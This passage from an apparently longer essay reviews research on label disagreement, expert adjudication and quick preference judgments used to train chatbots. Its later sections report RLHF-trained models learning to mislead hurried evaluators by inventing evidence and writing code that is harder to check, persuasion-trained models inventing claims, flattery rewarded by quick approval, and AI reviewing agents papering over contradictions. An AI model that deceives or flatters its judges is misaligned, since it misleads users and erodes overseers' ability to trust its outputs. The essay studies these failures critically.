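In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2023) had 426 users of a phone app compete for small prizes by classifying lung ultrasound clips. Users decided whether each clip showed no B-lines (bright streaks that can be a sign of fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines ("discrete") or B-lines that merge ("confluent"). The reference answer for each of 198 test clips was the most common answer among six experts. The combined answer of the app's more accurate users matched it on 88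 percent of the clips.

The published percentages work out to 24 mismatches. Eighteen were among the 36 clips that the experts had called discrete, one was among the 138 clips with no B-lines, and five were among the 24 with confluent lines. Discrete lines are the middle category, so people can miss them or take them for the more serious kind. Individual experts had trouble too, matching their own group's answer on only 64 percent of the discrete clips.

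The crowd and the experts also tended to be divided on the same clips, with a correlation of 0.70 between the levels of agreement within each group. On average, 89 percent of the experts agreed on clips where the crowd matched the reference answer, but only 60 percent agreed on clips where it didn't. Many of the crowd's apparent errors may therefore be on clips that the experts disagreed on too.

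This experiment shows more about expertise than about time, because the experts also answered quickly, taking about 15 seconds per clip. The crowd had feedback after every answer, and about half of the users whose answers counted reported medical experience. On average, each expert matched the majority of the other five 81 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the crowd. A single quick expert therefore predicted other experts' answers less accurately than the trained and filtered crowd did.

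Hate speech is harder to adjudicate because the categories are open to dispute. For *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020), pairs of trained annotators sorted 20,000 tweets from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They disagreed on 4,478, or 22 percent, and one of two experts, both doctoral students who had helped write the guidelines, then made the final decision.

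Criticism and hostility were the hardest labels to tell apart. Under the guidelines, a tweet saying that the Chinese Communist Party hid information about the virus was criticism, but one saying that hiding information was typical of the party could be hostility. Agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.64 for neutral tweets, 0.53 for hostility and 0.27 for criticism.

In 347 disputes, the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked. Most often, one annotator had chosen hostility and the other neutral, and the expert chose criticism. Vidgen and colleagues take this as evidence that such content is fundamentally ambiguous and needs expert adjudication. But if a tweet is ambiguous, the expert's decision makes the dataset more consistent without showing that either annotator was wrong.

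The final labels also contained mistakes. The researchers examined 340 tweets that their AI classifier had apparently got wrong and decided that in 58 cases the label was wrong instead. The 340 tweets came from a set of 2,000, so at least 2.9 percent of the set's labels were probably wrong.

### Testing the expert label

In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, Li, Good and Su (2015) studied sentences from medical abstracts whose expert labels readers can sometimes check for themselves. The sentences came from an existing dataset that recorded whether each one stated a link between a drug and a disease. The possible labels were a definite link, a speculative link, a statement that there was no link, and no claim either way. Li, Good and Su gave 60 of these sentences to online workers who had passed a short test, and ten workers judged each sentence.

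The crowd's answer matched the experts' on 43 of the 60 sentences, including all 20 where the three experts had been unanimous. All 17 mismatches were therefore among the 40 sentences where only two experts had agreed. If the mismatches had fallen at random, the chance of this would be roughly 1 in 4,000. This is some of the clearest support for the clustering claim, because the experts' votes determined which sentences counted as difficult, independently of the crowd's errors.

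But some of the crowd's "errors" may have been mistakes by the experts. One sentence reported that exposure to benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) before birth "has been suggested to contribute to" birth defects, including cleft lip or palate. The experts labeled the sentence as making no claim of a link. The crowd chose a speculative link, which plainly fits the wording.

The expert label shouldn't be the reference answer here. The question was what the sentence claimed, not whether the drug causes clefts, so medical knowledge gave the experts little advantage over a careful reader. Deferring to experts is easier to justify for a retinal photograph, because training helps people recognise a microaneurysm and colleagues can check the spot.

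Other mismatches don't show that the crowd was right. In a sentence about dental surgery, switching from one blood-thinning treatment to another could lead to clots, and the guidelines didn't explain how to label the first drug on its own. In another sentence, the dataset had marked an enzyme as a drug. Li and colleagues give examples of each problem but no counts, so it is unclear how many of the 17 mismatches were expert errors. They also judged the mismatches themselves, knowing which answer came from the crowd.

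The published dataset contained only the final labels, so its users couldn't see which ones had divided the experts. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the level of agreement alongside each label. That would let users give less weight to a two-to-one decision.

### Adjudicating chatbot answers

Initial readers can agree simply because they all miss an error. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers check chatbots' answers to health questions, section by section. Of the 1,741 sections that contained factual claims and had more than one reader, all the readers found an error in only six.

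Cecil and Freedman then had the language model GPT-5 look for errors too. They sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because the first readers disagreed with one another or with the model. Medical experts found errors in 84 percent of these sections, and fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, found errors in 75 percent. By either set of labels, a single first reader had caught only about a fifth of the errors.

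That figure probably makes the first readers look worse than they were, because adjudicators sometimes counted missing information and faulty citations as errors, and the first readers' instructions didn't ask them to look for those. But the readers also missed serious errors. An existing dataset had a similar problem. When the model flagged sections of medical answers that the dataset's annotators had passed, medical experts found errors in 78 percent of those sections.

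The model's apparent reliability depended heavily on the choice of reference answer. Only 2 percent of its error reports were correct when checked against sections on which all the first readers agreed, compared with 90 percent when checked against a set that included the adjudicated labels. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the model's reports had helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw.

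The adjudicators sometimes disagreed too. Two medical experts disagreed on 19 percent of the sections they both judged, and two fact-checkers disagreed on 33 percent. A single adjudicator's decision on such a section may therefore depend on who judged it.

### Seniority and pressure to agree

People can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Before their main study, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues watched three sleep technologists discuss disputed recordings in person. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert, and similar influences appeared when the three met by video. A junior member who doubts a senior colleague may decide that arguing isn't worth it, and the panel then records a unanimous answer that one member doesn't believe.

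Requiring experts to reach consensus can completely hide their disagreements. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed each of 110 photographs of the mouth and had to agree unanimously on a diagnosis. The researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can tell which diagnoses were obvious and which were compromises. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists followed a safer order, reading dental X-rays separately before discussing their differences. But the researchers considered tests of agreement "not applicable" because the final standard was a consensus, even though the separate readings would have let them measure how often the radiologists had disagreed.

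Defenders of discussion can reply that these are faults of particular procedures. In response to their pilot, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues hid the technologists' identities and had them exchange written reasons. More than a third of the disputes then remained unresolved, so the technologists evidently didn't feel obliged to agree. *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) compared panels that used an online tool with in-person adjudication. The grades were very similar, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.92 and 0.96. If face-to-face pressure had determined many of the grades, moving the discussion online should have changed more of them.

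Expert discussions can also help other people understand why a label is correct. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment with ten eye-care workers who weren't specialists. Those who read experts' discussions of difficult cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who only learned which of their labels were wrong.

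Anonymity removes the influence of rank, but a confident comment can still mislead. Some of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts saw no error at first, then reported one after seeing comments from the first readers or the model. The comments may have pointed out a real error, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive, mistaken comment could have the same effect.

Panels of AI agents can reach false agreement too. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found unresolved contradictions in 9 percent of the cases it audited. In one case, agents gave the same sign on a skull image opposite meanings, but the reviewing agent called their analyses consistent. In one system, the share of discussion steps with such conflicts rose from 5 percent in the first review to 82 percent in the last analysis.

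The order in which an adjudicator sees the material may reduce this influence. For *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge medical urgency, researchers wrote adjudication instructions for 217 cases on which emergency physicians disagreed. Under these instructions, the adjudicator reads the case before seeing the physicians' votes, then explains what separates the competing answers and what further information would settle the matter, so that the reason for the dispute is recorded with the final label.

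## Telling mistakes from lasting differences of opinion

When two people label the same item differently, one of them may have been careless, the question may have been unclear, or they may really disagree. A developer should discard a careless label and rewrite an unclear question. But if people disagree, reducing their answers to a majority vote discards accurate information about what they think.

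We can't tell from the votes alone why people answered differently. If 70 of 100 people answer yes, the other 30 may have misread the question, guessed, or thought about it carefully and disagreed.

### Spotting careless work

In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) trace disagreement to the item, the answer options or the worker. In one task, workers matched tweets to a list of news events. One tweet said that Norway kills more whales than any other country now that Japan has ceased whaling, and the closest option was "Japan whaling and dolphin hunting". Careful workers could easily disagree about whether that option fits, and the cause would be the list of options.

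Carelessness shows up across many items, so the researchers remove workers whose answers consistently differ from everyone else's, such as those who always pick the same option. They don't penalise a single dissent. This method could also remove someone who consistently holds an unusual view. Check questions with obvious answers, such as whether something is a truck, avoid that problem because people with unusual opinions can still answer them correctly.

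### Fifty labels for every photograph

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 labels for 10,000 tiny photographs, about 51 for each. Online workers each sorted 200 photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They took about 15 minutes, or less than five seconds per photograph, so these were quick judgments. The researchers excluded 14 workers who failed too many checks with obvious answers.

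Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that people were unanimous on only 35.7 percent of the photographs. The other 64 percent are not necessarily ambiguous, because among 51 people a single stray click breaks unanimity. If every label had a 2 percent chance of being a slip, people would be unanimous on about 36 percent of the photographs (0.98⁵¹) even if none were ambiguous. On half of the photographs, people differed while eight image-recognition models all agreed. Singh and Pakrashi treat these cases as critical failures of the models, but in many of them the human disagreement may be due only to a slip.

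The dissenting votes are more informative. Random slips would scatter across all the other categories, especially since Peterson and colleagues shuffled the positions of the labels. But people mostly confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and cars with trucks, as Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) report in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*. People largely agreed on most photographs and were divided on a smaller group, whose size depends on the cutoff for disagreement. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) cites around 30 percent for photographs with high disagreement, but its own, stricter cutoff picks out only 886, or 9 percent.

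These photographs are hard rather than contested, because the animal was either a cat or a dog and a sharper picture would usually settle which. Facial expressions are a better candidate for contested cases. Singh and Pakrashi also analysed a set of faces with up to ten labels each, and people were unanimous on 28 percent of them. With ten labels per face, stray clicks could explain that figure only if they made up about 12 percent of the labels, which is a high rate. Many of the split votes were between "sadness" and "neutral", and a photograph may not contain enough information to show which is right.

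The extra labels seem to have changed few of the original answers in CIFAR-10H. The original labels put exactly 1,000 photographs in each category, while *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) reports that the majority vote puts between 981 and 1,015 in each. At least 19 photographs must therefore have changed category, and probably more, since photographs moving into a category offset those moving out. This is compatible with the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, whose estimated error rate implies about 54 wrong labels in the same test set.

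### A hundred readers for every sentence pair

Language leaves more room for disagreement. In natural language inference, a common test for AI systems, people read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. The median time per label was 10 to 13 seconds.

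| Source of items | Items | Original labels per item | Majority answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8 |
| αNLI (which of two events better explains a story) | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6 |

The high figures for SNLI and MNLI don't show that the original labellers were careless. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which only three of the five had agreed. Suppose 70 percent of readers prefer one of two answers and the rest prefer the other. When five readers split three to two, there is a 30 percent chance that the three hold the less popular view. Asking 100 people would then change the majority answer on about 30 percent of such items, even if everyone had been equally careful. The changes amount to 3.8 percent of the full SNLI dataset and 5.1 percent of MNLI, not counting any among the pairs that nobody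 relabelled.

In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the five original labellers said the second sentence followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new labellers chose "neutral". Headphones can be silent, so the new labellers were right and the original label was probably a mistake. In another pair, a person glides along with a huge parachute, and the second sentence says the person is falling to safety with it. The new labels for this pair split 50 to 50.

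Nie and colleagues then asked a different 100 people about 200 items from each source. The second group's majority answer matched the first group's on 97 percent of the αNLI items, 94 percent of the SNLI items and 86 percent of the MNLI items, and the spread of votes was similar. A few careless workers can't explain a split that a new group reproduces, but a shared misreading could, because the second group would probably make the same mistake.

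### Explanations and a second look

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators (one of the researchers and three master's students in computational linguistics) labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, but had to write a sentence explaining each. For their considered judgments, made at least a month later, they read everyone's explanations without names, including their own, and decided whether each one made sense for its label.

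In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators disagreed completely at first:

| Label | Explanation | Author's later verdict | Other annotators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | It is $5 for a piece of newspaper | Withdrawn | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text gives only the lowest price | Upheld | 3 of 3 |
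| Neutral | The text doesn't give the maximum | Upheld | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Withdrawn | 2 of 3 |

This pair has a right answer, although votes for all three labels made it look contested. "As low as" sets a minimum and leaves the maximum open, so the label should be "neutral". The two people who chose the other labels withdrew them. But two colleagues accepted the argument for "contradiction" even though the person who made it had given it up, so other people's approval is not a reliable test either.

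Across the dataset, annotators upheld 89 percent of their own explanations. The next table counts each label once per sentence pair, however many annotators chose it. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, as in the chest X-ray study.

| | Explanations | Labels | Labels per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second look | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Upheld by the author | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
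| Upheld by at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it upheld their explanation. By that standard, 129 of the 878 labels, or 15 percent, were errors. The 500 pairs had 378 labels beyond one each, so errors account for at most about a third of the apparent disagreement. If the labelers' colleagues decide which labels are errors, the share rises to at most 62 percent. The increase in agreement is partly automatic, because removing the labels that colleagues reject leaves the ones they accept.

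Conversely, labels that looked like mistakes often turned out to have defenders. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their annotators' labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen each one. On a second look, the annotators rejected only 35 of the 100 least popular labels as errors. A developer who deleted rare labels as noise would mostly have deleted answers that someone still believed.

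People can also stand by a mistake. Of the 100 labels with the least support from colleagues, 53 survived because an annotator who had given the label upheld it, and some of those annotators were presumably stubborn. In one pair, a man steps through a doorway and "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". Tommy most likely hit the man in the doorway, but three annotators said it followed that Tommy had hurt his own head, and all three later upheld this.

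*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that withdrawals depended heavily on the annotator. It estimates that a typical annotator would withdraw about 7 percent of explanations, compared with 21 percent for an annotator one standard deviation more willing to do so and 2 percent for one who was one standard deviation less willing. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but the number of "errors" in such a dataset must partly reflect how willing its annotators are to admit them.

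The sentence pair made almost no difference to how often people withdrew an explanation. This doesn't necessarily count against the clustering claim, because all 500 pairs had divided their original labellers, so there were no easy pairs for comparison.

Chew and colleagues also found that on ambiguous pairs, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, while the odds of withdrawing an explanation were about a third lower. We would expect this if people were defending different but reasonable readings. But the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which pairs were ambiguous, so the result may be partly circular.

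### Asking the same person again

A simpler check is to have people label the same item again after they have had time to forget their first answer. As in the drift model, people with settled views should repeat their answers more often than people who are guessing, even if both groups' votes split the same way.

VariErr comes close to this design, but its annotators judged written explanations instead of labelling the pairs again. Reading their own argument may have helped persuade them again, so the 89 percent they upheld could overstate how often they would have repeated the label without rereading it.

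Whether someone repeats or changes an answer doesn't show whether it was right. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of short texts and explain how their own background had shaped each rating. The task took 32 minutes on average, and thinking about their background led some workers to change their view. There was no answer key, so we can't count these changes as corrected mistakes. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the workers would have changed their minds without being asked about their background, or whether being asked pushed them in a particular direction.

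### Matching the remedy to the cause

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to identify the cause of a disagreement before choosing a remedy for it. They asked each person for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single rating. Wide ranges indicate that people find the item ambiguous, and ranges that don't overlap indicate that they disagree.

For example, suppose two people rate how toxic a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. If one accepts anything from 0.1 to 0.8 and the other anything from 0.2 to 0.9, both are unsure. The ambiguity score is the average width of their ranges, 0.7. The disagreement score is the overlap expected by chance minus the actual overlap. Each range covers 86 percent of the other, and chance would give 70 percent, so the score is −0.16. If the ranges are instead 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, the ambiguity score is only 0.2. The ranges don't overlap,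 and chance would give 20 percent, so the disagreement score is +0.20.

Context reduces ambiguity. In one of the two tasks, people rated how closely two words are related, and the context was a sentence using each word. For example, "bank" and "money" seem closely related, but less so if the sentence is about a river bank. In the other task, people rated the toxicity of comments by Wikipedia editors, and the context was the comment each editor was replying to.

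To resolve disagreements, small groups discussed an item they had rated differently and wrote a general guideline for similar cases, which later raters followed.

| Remedy, and the items used to measure its effect | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Context: fall in ambiguity on the most ambiguous tenth | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Discussion: fall in disagreement on the most disputed tenth | 22.2% | 11.2% |

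Each task had only 50 items, so the top tenth was five. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when measured again, even if nothing has changed, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. Giving context for every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2.1 percent for word pairs and 3.5 percent for comments. In a simulation that gave each of the most uncertain items the remedy it seemed to need, both kinds of uncertainty fell on average. When Chen and Zhang included the items that needed no remedy, the overall reduction was not statistically significant.

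The approach is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Agreement after a discussion is also hard to interpret. One group discussed a comment telling someone to look something up on Google because they were an adult. If a guideline said that curt replies like this are not toxic, later raters would agree more because they were applying the same rule. Their agreement wouldn't show that anyone who found the comment toxic had made a mistake.

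### A test for genuine contest

These methods suggest a practical test. Researchers would first check that the people who disagree can answer obvious items correctly, then give them any missing context and clarify the question. The participants would explain their answers, read one another's reasons, and answer again after a few weeks. If they still disagreed, the researchers would ask whether any fact or proof could settle the matter. If one could, the item is unresolved but not contested.

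The blurry cat fails the test because a better photograph would settle the question. The newspaper pair fails because people withdrew the wrong answers after reading the reasons. The parachute pair might fail too, since the disagreement might disappear if the instructions specified whether "follows" means "must be true" or "is probably true". The curt comment could well pass, because people who have seen the whole conversation may still judge it differently.

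Collecting a few explained labels can take about as much work as collecting many quick ones. The four VariErr annotators each spent about five minutes on a pair over the two rounds, or about 20 minutes in total. ChaosNLI's 100 quick labels for an MNLI pair took about 22 minutes, at 13 seconds each. The explained labels reveal some of the mistakes behind a division of opinion that the quick labels only measure.

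Chew and colleagues warn that a stable split between two groups doesn't prove that both views are valid. The members of one group may agree because they share a bad shortcut or learned from the same guidelines. If specialists consistently give one answer and novices another, the novices may lack knowledge that would change their minds.

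## Quick preferences between AI answers

When people choose between two chatbot answers, a mistake and a difference of taste look the same in the data. Developers still train models on these choices, which people often make in about a minute.

### How choices train a model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. People rank possible answers, and developers combine the rankings if several people judged the same ones. A second AI model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any answer a score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

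Reward models commonly use the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)) for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B, where d is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives each answer an even chance, a gap of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. If 60 percent of people choose A, the gap is about 0.4, whether everyone was close to guessing or 60 percent firmly preferred A and 40 percent firmly preferred B, so you can't tell a hard pair from a contested one from the scores.

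### A minute per choice

The professional annotators in He and colleagues' study took 56 seconds on average to read a short conversation and two answers and choose the less harmful answer. They took 57 seconds when choosing the more helpful one. These figures exclude pauses of more than 30 seconds. Explaining a choice aloud afterwards took about five minutes.

The annotators didn't choose again, so the explanations don't provide a considered judgment to compare with the quick one. Three annotators judged each pair, and 20 to 23 percent of their labels differed from the majority label. This implies one of the three dissented on well over half the pairs.

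Annotators chose "neutral" 44 percent of the time when judging harmlessness and 31 percent when judging helpfulness. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one also tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. A neutral rating therefore partly reflects the annotator's habits, so it is an imperfect sign that two answers are equally good.

### Making the same choice again

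In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Choices repeated | Same answer preferred again | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 34 | 74 |
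| "Slightly better" | 29 | 17 | 59 |
| All | 75 | 51 | 68 |

People seem to have repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, which fits the clustering claim, but with so few choices the difference could easily be due to chance. Some changes may also have been mild, because switching to "about the same" counted as not repeating the choice.

The figures give a rough estimate of how reliable one label is. Suppose everyone has a lasting preference and each choice reports it correctly with probability q. Two choices then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A match rate of 74 percent gives a q of about 85 percent, and 59 percent gives about 71 percent. On these assumptions, a single "slightly better" label would be wrong nearly three times in ten.

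The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which made up 291 of the 821 usable judgments. The model predicted 73 percent of these choices, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would predict choices between pairs on which people were less decided.

People can also be inconsistent about very simple answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 44 cases in one dataset where the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion to report. In another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West was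 balanced or evasive.

Inconsistent ratings of a polite greeting are weak evidence against the clustering claim, even though few exchanges are easier to judge. Nothing about the greeting indicates whether it deserves 50 points or 100, but the same person would presumably always prefer it to an insult. The 44 cases are also a selection of inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common inconsistency is.

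In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. Those who rated similar requests less consistently gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of the requests. If these people's inconsistency came only from random slips, removing them should have changed far fewer verdicts. But someone who rates almost every request 100 will look consistent without thinking much about any of them, which could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings.

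Asking people for reasons doesn't reliably show whether they thought carefully. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers chose between two answers and then justified their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the time. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the substituted answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The experiment shows that people can give plausible reasons for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that their original preferences were arbitrary, because they could no longer see both answers and had little reason to distrust the page.

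### What filtering removes

Developers often clean preference data before training on it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings of each pair of answers. The scale ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Annotators could search the web to check facts and had to give a brief reason, so these judgments were probably more careful than most.

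For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. If those three differed by more than 2 points, they discarded the pair as too subjective or poorly judged. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. They published pairs with a rounded average of zero but didn't use them to train reward models.

Suppose five people give ratings of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The average is zero, a tie. But the average of the three closest ratings, 1, 2 and 2, rounds to 2, which means that the second answer is better. A label based on those three looks like a clear preference, although two of the five people clearly preferred the first answer.

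The disagreement rule can never discard a pair with five ratings, because at least three of them must favour the same answer, and three ratings on the same side differ by at most 2 points. Even a panel split three to two therefore appears fairly united after filtering.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the filtered ratings. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences most, and 0.89 is normally excellent. But if five people rated every pair by rolling a die, keeping the three closest ratings would also produce a weighted kappa of about 0.89. The real annotators were not guessing, since reward models trained on their labels did well on separate tests. The die example also assumes five ratings for every pair, while some real pairs had only three or four. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering with part of the high agreement, and the 0.89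 doesn't measure how much the annotators agreed before it.

Dropping weak preferences also assumes that "slightly better" means the same thing to everyone. In HelpSteer3, ratings of general, scientific and coding answers were most often close to "better" for one answer or the other, while ratings of answers in languages other than English clustered around a tie. A different company supplied the annotators for those languages, and the researchers suspect the companies may have trained people differently on how strongly to express a preference. Those prompts may also have been easier.

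Close pairs have the least reliable labels, and those labels can do a lot of damage, which is a good argument for removing them. Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels in a preference dataset before training reward models. Reversing labels on the closest pairs changed one model's preferred answer in 40 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the clearest pairs. However, reversing every label on the close pairs is harsher than replacing them with guesses. The reversed pairs resemble counterintuitive items, which filtering by agreement would leave in the dataset.

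### Experts and laypeople

Comparisons of lay and expert preferences give mixed results. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset on 56 percent of pairs (guessing would match 50 percent). The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with its annotators on only 63 percent.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists both rated language models' answers to mental-health questions above answers written by therapists. Both groups found the models' answers clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. Their agreement doesn't show that the models' advice would work better, since a pleasant style could influence therapists as well as general users.

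Expert agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's position. The last figure is imprecise (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), but if experts do differ that much about endorsement, a layperson who disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong.

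HelpSteer3 had specialists judge pairs of answers about science and code, but it didn't have laypeople judge the same pairs. So it can't show whether expertise matters more for a coding question than for a request for a story, where there may be no fact to check.

### Training against a hurried judge

Misjudging a small share of answers can cause a large problem when developers select or train for high scores. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's answers are wrong but so persuasive that hurried judges prefer them to correct ones. A developer who generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval will keep one of these wrong answers 73 percent of the time, because that is how often the 64 include at least one. Training on the scores has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring answers more common.

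Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question from the QuALITY reading test and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right, with the passage available. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

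The researchers trained models on automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

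| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before (%) | After (%) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Before the model was trained, evaluators were close to guessing when its answer to a reading question was wrong. Afterwards, they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. In effect, training had turned hard items into counterintuitive ones. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

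A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how typical this result is. They examined the code and found that the language model was given only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. At least 86 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given any of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

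Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading setup or the programming task.

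In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team defended withholding the passage as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long article. That fairly describes some labelling, but a judge who never sees the passage is much worse off than one who has it for three minutes. The error rates still measure how people judged those models. They show what can happen when training rewards answers without any way to check them, but are a poor guide to what happens when the answers can be checked.

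Other evidence supports the general concern, which Chandna and colleagues accept. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small language models for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, the models went from about one invented claim per game to more than six. The reward was for persuasion alone and involved no human judges, so the result shows how training can encourage invention, but not how often ordinary preference training does.

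*RLHS* (2025) compares immediate approval of advice with approval given in hindsight, after a simulation of its consequences. Models trained on immediate feedback received higher immediate ratings, but models trained on hindsight feedback received higher hindsight ratings and served users' interests better. The considered judgment here draws on information about consequences that a careful reader of the original answer wouldn't have.

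Quick approval can also reward flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research showing that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

### Whose judgment should prevail

If a considered judgment contradicts a quick preference, developers have to decide whether to replace the label. Coyne argues that this decision depends on the role of annotators, and distinguishes three views of that role.

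On the extension view, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time to label themselves, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with, however carefully the annotator chose it. OpenAI's researchers took roughly this view when they built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. Coyne thinks this view suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

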